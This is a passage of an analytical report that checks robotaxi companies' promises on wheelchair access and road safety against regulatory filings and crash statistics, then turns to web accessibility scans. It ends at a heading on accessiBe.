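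Regulators have since become more willing to allow cars without steering wheels. The Nevada Independent reported in 2026 that Zoox had received approval to deploy up to 2,500 of them over two years. Zoox designed its vehicle from scratch, but Streetsblog reports that it can't accommodate wheelchairs. In 2025, the National Council on Disability recommended that NHTSA grant exemptions for such cars faster, but only after manufacturers submitted plans for serving disabled passengers, including wheelchair users. Zoox had told the council that it had ideas for a ramp, room for a wheelchair to turn and a docking system.

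### Securing a wheelchair with no driver

A powered wheelchair can weigh more than its occupant and has to be fixed to the vehicle so that it doesn't move in a crash. The standard method uses four straps. Most people can't attach these while sitting in the chair, so the driver does it. Every autonomous vehicle expert the National Council on Disability consulted named this as an obstacle to driverless wheelchair-accessible vehicles.

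Some wheelchair users who own a van use a docking station instead. A pin on the chair locks into a bracket on the van's floor and releases without anyone else's help. But installers fit each station to one owner's chair, and a robotaxi would have to secure chairs of many sizes.

A team led by Purdue University won a US Department of Transportation design competition with a prototype vehicle that lowered a ramp automatically and secured wheelchairs with a dock. The dock adjusted to the height of a pin on the wheelchair and could secure any chair with a compatible pin, but no manufacturer makes those pins, according to Brad Duerstock, who led the team. Wheelchair makers have little reason to add them while no public vehicle has the dock, and vehicle makers have little reason to install docks for chairs without pins. A coalition called SecureRide is working on common standards that might resolve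 this. One robotaxi company could hardly do so alone, so the companies are right that securing wheelchairs is a real problem.

Robotaxi companies have a weaker case on the vehicles themselves. In 2022 a Waymo representative told the magazine *New Mobility* that the company was "focused on building a driver, not a vehicle". In July 2026 another representative told a committee of the Council of the District of Columbia that Waymo had found no electric vehicle that was fully wheelchair-accessible and could also take its technology. *As Waymo expands fleet, some wheelchair users will be left at curb* (Corbin Girnus, 2026) reports both statements. Electric cars are harder to make wheelchair-accessible because they usually have a bulky battery under the floor, which gets in the way of a ramp.

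But Waymo buys enough cars to ask a manufacturer for a different floor, though it might have to wait several years and pay a lot for it. In June 2026 it recalled nearly 3,900 cars, almost its entire US fleet, according to a filing by taxi companies in the Nevada Transportation Authority's *Meeting Notice and Agenda* (2026). Waymo's newer model, the Ojai, has not solved the problem, since the company still sends people who can't ride in its driverless cars to vans with human drivers.

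May Mobility, which runs small autonomous shuttles for public transport, shows that a self-driving vehicle can have a wheelchair ramp. It uses hybrid Toyota Sienna minivans, which have smaller batteries than fully electric vehicles. BraunAbility converts some of them by adding a rear ramp and a wheelchair space, leaving seats for two other passengers. May Mobility includes accessible vehicles at every site where it operates. In the rural town of Grand Rapids, Minnesota, it started in 2022 with five vehicles, three of them accessible, and offered rides on weeknights and weekends when other options weren't available.

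May Mobility keeps an employee on board who helps wheelchair users in and fastens their chairs. This gives up the wage savings that make robotaxis attractive to their owners. It can make sense for May Mobility because much of its business supplements public transport, where the law requires wheelchair access. Waymo sells rides directly to the public and has no equivalent customer requiring ramps.

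Aurora also tested its technology on the Sienna, one of the minivans most often converted for wheelchair users. But in 2024 it told the National Council on Disability that it had no plans to include wheelchair-accessible vehicles when it put those vans into public service. The council concluded that May Mobility was the only company it had researched that was developing an accessible autonomous vehicle for public use.

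Tesla has since said that it is developing an autonomous vehicle specifically for wheelchair users. India Herdman, one of its policy advisers, made the statement at the Washington hearing, according to PCWPlus' *Kerekesszékeseknek készít önvezető autót a Tesla* (2026), a Hungarian news report. She gave no design or launch date. EVwire reports that Tesla's separate two-seat robotaxi, the Cybercab, will have braille labels, grab points and a seat at about the height of a standard wheelchair. Those features should help people who can transfer from their wheelchair, but not those who must stay in it. Cruise had offered far more evidence that it was developing a vehicle for that group, including a working prototype and a target year, but never put it into service.

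### Waymo's vans with human drivers

For now, Waymo offers some wheelchair users a van with a human driver from another company. Its help page, *Wheelchair-accessible vehicles*, describes three levels of service.

| City | How a rider gets a wheelchair-accessible van |
|---|---|
| San Francisco and Los Angeles | Requests it in the Waymo app |
| Phoenix | Calls Waymo's support staff, who order one |
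| Las Vegas | Calls one of three local cab companies |

By September 2026, Waymo ran driverless services in 16 US metropolitan areas (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Launches Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas*). Waymo's help page lists arrangements for accessible vans in only some of these areas, and Atlanta is not among them. San Francisco and Los Angeles are the only cities where riders who need an accessible van can order one in much the same way as other passengers order a car. Uber and Lyft already offered accessible vans in both cities, and California helped pay for them, so Waymo could probably find contractors there more easily than elsewhere.

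Where the app service works, it's useful because the van's driver can help the passenger board, secure the wheelchair and fasten the passenger's seat belt, which no robotaxi can do. But Waymo's help page gives no completion rates or waiting times for the vans, so it doesn't show whether their service is as good as the driverless cars'.

The National Council on Disability doubts that referring riders to human-driven accessible vans can work in the long run, because those vans are already scarce. Referrals add capacity only if the robotaxi company pays for more vans or more hours. If Waymo and Uber both send riders to the same few contractors, the number of vans may not increase. Robotaxis could even reduce the supply by taking customers from the taxi companies that own accessible cabs, which had already become scarcer when ride-hailing arrived.

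Zoox has described a better version of the same arrangement. It told the council that third parties would provide accessible vans through its app, with similar prices and waiting times. That is close to a promise of equal service, and paired test requests like those in New York could show whether Zoox keeps it.

### Nevada's permit and Kelsey Brickl's petition

By November 2024, 42 states had laws on fully autonomous vehicles. The National Council on Disability found that none of them required ride services to have wheelchair-accessible autonomous vehicles. It identified only Nevada as both requiring companies to let passengers request an accessible vehicle and prohibiting discrimination more generally.

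Under the Nevada Legislature's *Autonomous Vehicle Network Companies* (2026), a company that can't provide an accessible driverless car must direct the passenger to an accessible alternative, "if available". The company doesn't have to own or hire an accessible vehicle, or make sure that one arrives, so Streetsblog overstates the duty when it describes it as providing wheelchair-accessible vehicles on request. Many states had already imposed the same weak duty on Uber and Lyft.

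The law also bars companies from charging people more for "transportation services" because of a physical disability. But it defines those services as rides in fully autonomous vehicles, so the ban doesn't appear to cover the fare a passenger pays a cab company after a referral. Regulated taxi fares in Las Vegas offer some protection, but a private van company can charge much more.

Kelsey Brickl, a disability rights advocate from New York, uses a 388-pound powered wheelchair and can't ride in an ordinary car. When she was planning a trip to Las Vegas, she told Corbin Girnus, one company quoted her hotel $373 each way to and from the airport. Another quoted $254 but couldn't take a chair heavier than 300 pounds. She and her husband changed hotels so they could buy a $1,000 "VIP arrival experience" that included transport.

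Waymo applied in June 2026 for a permit to run up to 1,000 driverless cars in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas. Once an applicant meets the requirements, the Nevada Transportation Authority must issue a permit within 30 days. In July, a group of taxi companies with more than 1,000 cabs asked to join the case, citing unfair competition and recent problems with Waymo's cars. The presiding commissioner denied the request. He wrote that Waymo's safety record was not a criterion for the permit, that the objections didn't justify a hearing, and that nobody could become a party until there was one.

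On 20 August the Nevada Transportation Authority unanimously approved applications from Waymo, Tesla (for up to 5,000 cars) and Uber's subsidiary Aviari (for up to 1,000). The companies had to meet the state's accessibility requirements before starting service, according to the Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026).

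Six days later, Brickl asked the authority to halt Waymo's rollout until the company showed how it would serve people with wheelchairs like hers. The authority replied that someone who wasn't a party to the case could challenge the decision only in court. Streetsblog objected that Nevada law allows 15 days to ask for a reversal. The standard notice on the authority's orders gives those 15 days only to "any party", so the authority's reading seems correct.

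Brickl called the procedure "deliberate and circular". It was circular in practice, because a person could join the case only at a hearing and the authority had decided not to hold one, but the evidence doesn't show that it was deliberate. She could have filed a protest before the July deadline. Her objection would have relied on the law that governs robotaxis, whereas the taxi companies relied partly on a law that doesn't apply to robotaxis. Even then, she might not have gotten a hearing. She said she could not realistically bring an emergency lawsuit in Nevada because of her disabilities.

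Waymo opened to the public in Las Vegas on 14 September despite the petition (Chen, 2026, *Waymo's robotaxis are now available in Las Vegas*). Listing three cab companies probably satisfies the referral rule as written, but it doesn't answer Brickl's main questions. She had asked who would take the passengers Waymo turned away and whether the vans could carry a heavy powered chair. Her own trip from the airport might have fallen outside Waymo's service anyway, because robotaxi companies needed separate permission from the county to operate there.

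Waymo told Corbin Girnus that accessibility was "a fundamental part" of its mission, and that it would comply with Nevada's requirements and was assessing how to go beyond them. It told Streetsblog that it was committed to working with manufacturers, researchers and disabled people towards driverless cars that could serve all riders, but didn't say when it expected to have such a car.

A spokesperson for the authority said that staff check the accessibility requirement before issuing the final permit, but didn't explain how. The authority's draft order for Aviari lists five sections of the law that staff would check the company's app against. The list isn't exhaustive, but it omits the section on wheelchair users. Outsiders will also find it hard to learn whether referrals produce rides. Companies have to keep records of trips and complaints, but the authority can inspect these records only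 to investigate complaints and may not publish them.

### The choice facing Washington

Washington had not yet allowed robotaxis, so it still had a chance to set stricter terms. In 2026 its council considered a bill to allow them from 2028. The bill required apps to let disabled people request and receive rides but didn't mention wheelchairs. Stanley and other blind residents wanted driverless cars as soon as possible, while some wheelchair users wanted to keep the companies out until they had accessible vehicles. Heidi Case, a local disability advocate, called the bill "déjà vu all over again". The city had required a share of its taxis to be accessible but had set no such requirement for Uber and Lyft, and accessible taxi service had since got worse.

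A 2018 law required the city to study the effects of autonomous vehicles, including their effects on disabled residents. The National Council on Disability found that the resulting report left out disabled residents. The city council has now put off the decision on robotaxis until 2027.

Keeping robotaxis out and letting them in without conditions would each harm some disabled people. If robotaxis are kept out until companies design and build an accessible model, which could take years, drivers will go on refusing guide dogs in the meantime. Letting robotaxis in without conditions would remove one of the few things that might make companies start work on an accessible model. It could also weaken public transport, which wheelchair users can ride. Streetsblog cites studies finding that about half of the trips on services like Uber replace public transport or other more sustainable ways of travelling.

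Until driverless vans can carry wheelchair users, a city could allow robotaxis only if wheelchair users can get a human-driven van within a set time. New York's experience with Uber and Lyft suggests that large companies can meet such a standard, at least in a dense city with plenty of vans. The condition would have to specify how many requests must be met and who pays for the vans. Otherwise a company could comply by providing a list of phone numbers, as Waymo appears to have done in Las Vegas.

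Federal law doesn't settle what robotaxi companies must do for disabled riders. The Autonomous Vehicle Accessibility Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in January 2024, would have stopped states from discriminating against disabled people when licensing the use of fully autonomous cars, but it didn't define discrimination. The National Council on Disability wants Congress to go further and require robotaxi companies to keep a share of their fleet accessible in every community they serve. The companies would have to bring in these vehicles instead of relying on vans that local wheelchair users already depend on.

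## Robotaxi companies' promises about road safety

Robotaxi companies also promised their cars would crash less often than human drivers. This promise is easier to check than a promise to serve everyone, because governments already record human drivers' crashes and estimate how far they drive. Waymo says its cars are "already making roads safer" where they operate. The evidence supports this on ordinary city streets, but there is much less evidence for freeways and for other companies.

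### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had, regardless of fault, with the number it would expect from average human drivers over the same distance in the same places. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo publishes. The confidence intervals show how much chance could have shifted the result, and are approximate because they are calculated as if the human rate were known exactly.

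| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

To build the benchmark, Waymo uses police crash records and official traffic estimates for the areas where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since denser areas have more crashes per mile. It also raises the human injury rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. It does not make this correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

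Waymo's reduction in injury crashes has held up as its fleet grew. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) cites an early Waymo study that found 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over 7.1 million miles. The reduction is now 82%, over almost forty times the distance, but it varies a lot by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected for human drivers, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 expected.

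### Matched roads and matched reports

A robotaxi crash rate means little without a comparison to human drivers on similar roads. In San Francisco, Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 90% below its benchmark of 6.71 for human drivers. The same rate would be only 66% below the Phoenix benchmark of 1.95.

Comparing robotaxis with human drivers also requires counting the same kinds of crashes for both. Robotaxi companies have had to report scrapes that few human drivers would mention to the police. To address this, three researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). They judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 22% of the crashes to the police.

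Teoh and colleagues counted 64 of the 372 driverless Waymo crashes in their sample. The cars had covered about 50 million miles, so their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. If all 372 crashes had been counted, Waymo would have appeared to crash 83% more often than people do.

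Another common mistake is to compare crashes with crashed vehicles. A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles, and robotaxi companies count only their own vehicles. Waymo notes that in 2022 Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Using 1.9 as the benchmark would understate the rate for human drivers by 42%.

The human injury rates that Teoh and colleagues used in the IIHS study can also be used to check Waymo's benchmark. After the same correction for unreported injuries, they come to about 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 2.5 in Los Angeles, almost exactly Waymo's figures. In San Francisco, their rate is about 1.9, while Waymo's is 6.71. Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area, whereas Waymo gives most weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Waymo's method is probably fairer, but using the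 lower San Francisco rate would change its overall reduction in injury crashes from 82% to about 71%.

### Why deaths take longer to measure

The United States had about 1.34 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2022, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At that rate, human drivers would cause between three and four deaths over the distance Waymo has driven. Even a company with no deaths would need to drive about 224 million miles (3 ÷ 1.34 × 100 million) to show that its rate was lower, because a company with the human rate would average three deaths over that distance but still have a 5% chance of none.

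Smaller improvements take much more driving to detect. Suppose robotaxis are 20% safer than human drivers. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, a study must cover enough miles that human drivers would be expected to have about 140 of the events it counts. That is more than 10 billion miles if the study counts deaths, and about 37 million if it counts injury crashes, which occur 3.77 times per million miles in Waymo's human benchmark.

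Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes in 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would average about one over 50 million miles and have roughly a one-in-three chance of having none, so the absence of fatal Waymo crashes is almost no evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer of them than human drivers do.

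At the same rate, 271 million miles would produce about six fatal crashes, nearly enough for a useful test. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles where it operates to get a statistically significant result, and it doesn't yet report deaths separately. Any fatal crashes should already be among the three in the table's first row, unless Waymo was still waiting for the police report.

### Objections to a benchmark run by the company

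Waymo chooses which safety results to feature, and in June 2025 it changed its safety website to focus on the most severe outcomes, according to its release notes (Waymo, 2025). The IIHS study, which covers all crashes serious enough to report to the police, shows a 68% reduction, smaller than the 82% to 95% on Waymo's page. Waymo says severe crashes matter most for safety, and it still offers data on minor ones for download.

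Empty robotaxis also lower the injury count, because nobody is inside to get hurt. Jang compared crashes reported by all robotaxi operators with a national sample of crashes involving human drivers. Someone was hurt in 28% of the robotaxi crashes and 66% of those with human drivers. When the robotaxi had passengers, someone was hurt in 44% of crashes, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo responds that its figures include people outside its cars, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Crashes with airbag deployments fell by as much as injury crashes, so the lack of passengers probably explains only a small part of the reduction.

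The average human driver is also a weak benchmark, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues point out that beating it doesn't make a robotaxi "safe". Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. An insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo did use a stricter benchmark, people driving newer cars, and found that Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than those drivers over 25 million miles. Waymo would also like to compare itself with ride-hailing drivers but says no suitable public data exist. Uber's safety reports are of little use for this comparison because they leave out nonfatal injuries.

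Waymo's own researchers developed the method and published it in peer-reviewed papers, including Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, which covers 56.7 million miles. Outsiders can repeat the calculation using public crash reports and the mileage Waymo publishes, but they have to trust that the mileage is accurate.

They also rely on crash descriptions written by the companies. Jang used a language model to classify which vehicle struck the other based on these descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the robotaxi struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only 7 of them that way. The people who read similar descriptions for IIHS may have been misled too. Such errors would matter more for their finding that Waymo rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than for the overall 68%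 reduction, which doesn't depend on who hit whom.

Robotaxis could also add to traffic. With an 82% lower crash rate, 100 robotaxi miles lead to as many injury crashes as 18 miles of human driving. Robotaxis therefore reduce injuries if every 100 miles they drive, including empty ones, replace more than 18 miles driven by people. That seems likely even if many passengers would otherwise have taken a bus. Waymo uses the wrong threshold when it says total driving would have to grow by more than 80% to cancel out the benefit.

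### School buses and freeway work zones

Crash rates miss dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's own account, traces the problem to a software release that August. A car would slow or stop for the bus, then drive on because its software wrongly calculated that the car was in the way. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

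The release went to the whole driverless fleet, so all 3,067 cars had the flaw at once. They all received the fix between 5 and 17 November. NHTSA had opened an investigation in October after learning of one incident, reasoning that there had probably been others because the fleet was driving two million miles a week.

The fix did not end the violations. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a question about whether the bus's signals were active. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the federal accident investigator. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo looked at how often human drivers pass stopped school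 buses, but it left the figures out of its notice, so it is unclear whether its cars did so more often.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars to determine whether the fix was adequate. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. The Austin school district had documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools another six. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). Later changes may have solved most of the problem, but a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it, and schools were closed for part of that time.

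NHTSA also opened an investigation in January 2026 after a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. NHTSA said the child ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries.

Freeway work zones have been another recurring problem. Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June 2026 after at least 13 cases of its cars driving into them, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reported that the incidents Waymo reviewed took place in Phoenix and the Bay Area in April and May, and that the company temporarily restricted its cars' driving.

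In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard". The order followed further work-zone encounters on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Waymo's benchmark excludes freeways, so the 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes is not evidence that its cars are safe on them.

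### What companies have to report

Two reporting rules made the crash comparisons possible, though neither was designed for comparing robotaxis with people. Since 2014, California has required companies testing self-driving cars to report any crash that causes injury or property damage, however slight. In 2021, NHTSA introduced a similar national requirement, the Standing General Order. The federal order requires crash reports but not mileage, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage.

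Companies also fill in the forms differently. For a car with no driver, Waymo enters "none" as the type of operator, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Jang found that filtering the 2021 to 2024 reports for "none" returned 455 Waymo incidents and one from all other companies combined. A researcher who did this could easily mistake Waymo's record for the whole industry's.

NHTSA loosened its crash-reporting order in June 2025 by adding minimum levels of property damage. It also removed the zip code from the form, then restored it in September. The damage minimums do little harm to injury comparisons because companies must still report injuries. Teoh and colleagues think the minimums could even help, since 78% of the crashes they read about were too minor to use. They would rather NHTSA required monthly mileage for each location and limited how much of a crash description companies can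 black out. A stricter crash order would still miss most of the school-bus violations because the vehicles didn't hit anything.

### Cruise and the pedestrian in San Francisco

Cruise made similar safety claims based on much less driving. In April 2023 it said its cars had been in 54% fewer collisions than human drivers over their first million driverless miles. That July it ran full-page newspaper advertisements with the line "humans are terrible drivers".

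On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Most human drivers would have known not to move the car.

Cruise knew about the dragging when its staff met regulators the next day. A law firm Cruise later hired found that the staff had tried to play the full video, that a poor internet connection had probably interfered, and that none of them had mentioned the dragging aloud. The California DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written report to NHTSA.

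The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide. In 2024 it agreed to pay $112,500 to California's Public Utilities Commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 to settle a federal criminal case, in which it admitted filing a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

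Cruise's fines came to about $2.1 million, so losing its permits and the public's trust hurt the company far more. The federal penalties were for incomplete or false reports, not for claiming that its cars were safer than human drivers. Without a reporting requirement, NHTSA would have had a much weaker case.

It is still unclear whether that claim was true. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 driverless Cruise crashes worth reporting to the police. Of these, 38 happened in 2023, when Waymo had 16. They could not calculate a matched crash rate because they lacked Cruise's mileage by city and year. They judged Cruise's cars slightly more likely than Waymo's to have been the main cause of a crash, but there were too few crashes to show a real difference.

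### Tesla's dates and its missing data

Tesla's best-known promises were about when driverless cars would arrive. In 2016 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In 2019 he predicted more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Austin in June 2025, using about a dozen cars, each with an employee supervising.

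As late as August 2026, Bonk could say only that Tesla's Austin fleet was probably running without supervision (*Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, 2026). In November, Fort Worth became the seventh city where Tesla offered rides without a safety monitor, after Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa (IT之家, *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启*, 2026). By December, the fleet had more than 1,300 vehicles, according to a crowd-sourced count cited in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari). Musk's pay package now includes a target of a million robotaxis.

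Tesla delivered a driverless service years later than Musk had promised. It is harder to establish whether the service is safer than human driving. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that Tesla announced one million unsupervised miles on 3 September, up from 380,000 in late July. On 2 December, Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles without saying whether they included supervised driving. They could all be unsupervised, since a fleet of 1,300 cars could have added nine million miles in those three months if each car averaged 77 miles a day.

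Tesla has to report crashes under the same federal order as Waymo. But in 2025 it had NHTSA withhold the descriptions of its robotaxi crashes as confidential business information, so outsiders could not judge them the way IIHS judged Waymo's. Tesla also hasn't published a breakdown of its miles by city and level of supervision. At the rate in Waymo's Austin benchmark, human drivers would have about 33 injury crashes in 10 million miles. If all of Tesla's 10 million miles were driverless, that would be enough to detect a reduction as large as Waymo's, provided Tesla released the data.

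## Web accessibility promises and what users found

Outsiders can judge a robotaxi's safety only if its owner releases enough crash descriptions and mileage data. A website is easier to inspect because it sends its code to every visitor, so researchers can look for missing image descriptions or unlabelled form fields without the company's permission. One group has scanned a million home pages for such faults every year since 2019.

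### How blind people use a web page

A screen reader is software that reads a page aloud or sends it to a braille display. It works from the page's code, so it can't rely on visual cues such as size or position. Because it presents one item at a time, users press keys to jump to the next heading, link or form field instead of listening to everything. In WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results* (2026), 68% of respondents said they were most likely to start with the headings when looking for something on a long page. That works only if the developer marked the headings in the code instead of just making the text large and bold.

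An image needs a description in the code, called alternative text. Without one, the screen reader may skip the image or read out its file name, and if the image is also a link, the user can't tell where it leads. Form fields need labels in the code for the same reason. *In the Matter of accessiBe Inc* (2025), a complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission, describes a mortgage calculator with a box for the down payment. The words "Down Payment" appeared above the box and 20% inside it, but a blind visitor heard only the word "text".

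Low contrast mainly affects people with poor sight who read the screen by eye. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the international technical standard, define contrast as (L₁ + 0.05) ÷ (L₂ + 0.05), where L₁ is the brightness of the lighter colour and L₂ is the brightness of the darker one, from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Black text on white has a contrast of 21. Ordinary text needs at least 4.5, and a common mid-grey on white just fails at 4.48.

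WCAG contains dozens of testable criteria at three levels. Level A covers the most basic needs, such as image descriptions and using the page without a mouse. Level AA adds criteria such as the contrast minimum and is the level most laws and policies require. The World Wide Web Consortium, which publishes the guidelines, doesn't recommend requiring the strictest level, AAA, for whole sites, because some content can't meet it.

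A site complies with a WCAG level only if everything on it meets every relevant criterion. An online shop with one unlabelled form field fails, and so does one whose checkout no blind person can use. Failure rates are high partly because the standard is so strict, and they don't show how many sites are unusable.

### A yearly scan of a million home pages

WebAIM, a nonprofit based at Utah State University, scans the home pages of the million most popular websites each February. According to WebAIM (2025), its software loads each page, runs its scripts and checks the resulting code. It counts only errors that noticeably affect users and very likely violate WCAG level A or AA. Six kinds of error make up 96% of those it finds. Priority Pixels, a British web agency, gives the latest figures in *Web accessibility is getting worse according to the 2026 WebAIM Million report*.

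| Detected failure | Home pages, 2025 | Home pages, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Low-contrast text | 79.1% | 83.9% |
| Images without alternative text | 55.5% | 53.1% |
| Form fields without labels | 48.2% | 51.0% |
| Links with no text | 45.4% | 46.3% |
| Buttons with no text | 29.6% | 30.6% |
| Page language not stated | 15.8% | 13.5% |

Most of these errors are easy to fix. In Pope Tech's *The Human Side of the Web with Jared Smith* (2026), WebAIM's director quoted a blogger who complained that technology companies would spend millions on a glove that translates sign language badly, but wouldn't spend ten minutes describing their images.

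The scan finds only some of the barriers on a page, so a page without detected errors may still be hard to use. It can detect that an image has no description, but usually not that the description is wrong. For example, it would pass a photo of a steak described as "brown bread". It does flag obvious cases, such as a description that is only a file name or the word "image". In 2025, about 13% of the images with alternative text had a description of that kind or one that repeated nearby text.

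WebAIM also scans only home pages, while people usually visit a site to buy, book or read something on another page. In *State of Ecommerce Accessibility 2026*, Davies (2026) scanned 59,400 product pages from online shops that run on different software. Of these pages, 96% failed at least one automated WCAG check, and 64% had an error in the most serious category, such as one that could stop a customer from choosing a product option. At least for shops, the home page scan doesn't seem to exaggerate the problem.

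The share of home pages with detected failures fell from 97.8% in 2019 to 94.8% in 2025, then rose to 95.9% in 2026. In the next table, the yearly shares come from *This, Still Not for Everyone* (Ott, 2026), and the errors and page sizes come from successive editions of the scan, including WebAIM (2021, 2022, 2023). An element is a piece of a page's code, such as a paragraph, a button or an invisible box that holds other elements.

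| Year | Pages with detected failures | Errors per page | Elements per page | Errors per 100 elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 98.1% | 60.9 | 864 | 7.0 |
| 2021 | 97.4% | 51.4 | 887 | 5.8 |
| 2022 | 96.8% | 50.8 | 955 | 5.3 |
| 2023 | 96.3% | about 50 | 1,050 | 4.8 |
| 2024 | 95.9% | 56.8 | 1,173 | 4.8 |
| 2025 | 94.8% | 51.0 | 1,257 | 4.1 |
| 2026 | 95.9% | 56.1 | 1,437 | 3.9 |

Ott, a web designer, thinks a statistician would probably call the latest rise in failing pages normal variation. Sampling error alone probably doesn't explain the rise, since with a million pages it would shift the share by only a few hundredths of a percentage point. But the list of popular sites changes every year, and WebAIM sometimes changes its method. Studio 24, a web agency, notes that slightly different sampling and tests may explain part of the jump in errors in 2024. One bad year is therefore weak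 evidence of a lasting decline. The evidence that progress has been slow is much stronger, because the share of failing pages has been between 94% and 99% in every scan.

### Fewer errors per element, more per page

From 2025 to 2026, the error rate per element fell while the number of errors per page rose:

- 2025: 51 ÷ 1,257 = 4.06%
- 2026: 56.1 ÷ 1,437 = 3.90%

Pages grew by 14% between 2025 and 2026. At the 2025 error rate, the larger pages would have averaged 58.3 errors. The growth in page size therefore added about 7 errors per page, while the lower error rate reduced the total by about 2. *The WebAIM Million Report 2026* (Priority Pixels and Lancaster and Cutmore, 2026) gives the growth as 22.5% in a single year, but that is the growth since 2024.

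The difference is larger over a longer period. From 2020 to 2026, errors per element fell by 45%, but errors per page fell by only 8% because pages grew by 66%. A company that promised in 2020 to nearly halve its errors per element could have kept that promise and still left visitors with almost as many barriers on each page.

WebAIM considers errors per element unreliable on its own, because developers can lower the rate by adding hundreds of invisible layout boxes to a page without removing any barriers. Errors per page better reflect what a visitor experiences, though imperfectly, since few visitors use every part of a page. One disabled participant in a survey cited by Lancaster and Cutmore could often finish a task, but "only by taking on extra effort or workarounds".

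In *Websites got less accessible in 2026 as AI sped up the build*, McSaveney (2026) reports that WebAIM thinks the 2026 results probably reflect more use of ready-made code libraries and AI-assisted coding. He also cites a survey of 2,530 digital professionals by Level Access, which sells accessibility testing. Among those who used AI, 51% said it had sped up development, but only 30% said the same of testing. If developers build faster than they test, more errors will reach the public.

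That explanation is plausible, but the scan can't confirm it because it doesn't show who or what wrote the code. Pages were also growing long before AI coding tools became common. McSaveney points to the rapid spread of ARIA, extra code that describes custom menus and buttons to screen readers and that AI tools often add carelessly. But from 2025 to 2026, average errors rose only from 57 to 59 on pages with ARIA, compared with 27 to 42 on pages without it, so misuse of ARIA probably isn't the main reason for the increase.

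Screen reader users give a slightly more positive picture than the scan. In WebAIM's survey of July and August 2026, 32% said web content had become more accessible over the past year, 23% said it had become less accessible and 45% saw no change. The survey had 1,780 respondents, most of whom rated themselves advanced users, and WebAIM didn't control who took part. Some may also have reported improvement because they visit a few familiar sites that have improved, or because they have found better ways around the barriers. Sixty percent said they used AI to generate image descriptions, but 84% thought better websites would help them more than better assistive technology.

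### accessiBe's promise of an accessible web by 2025

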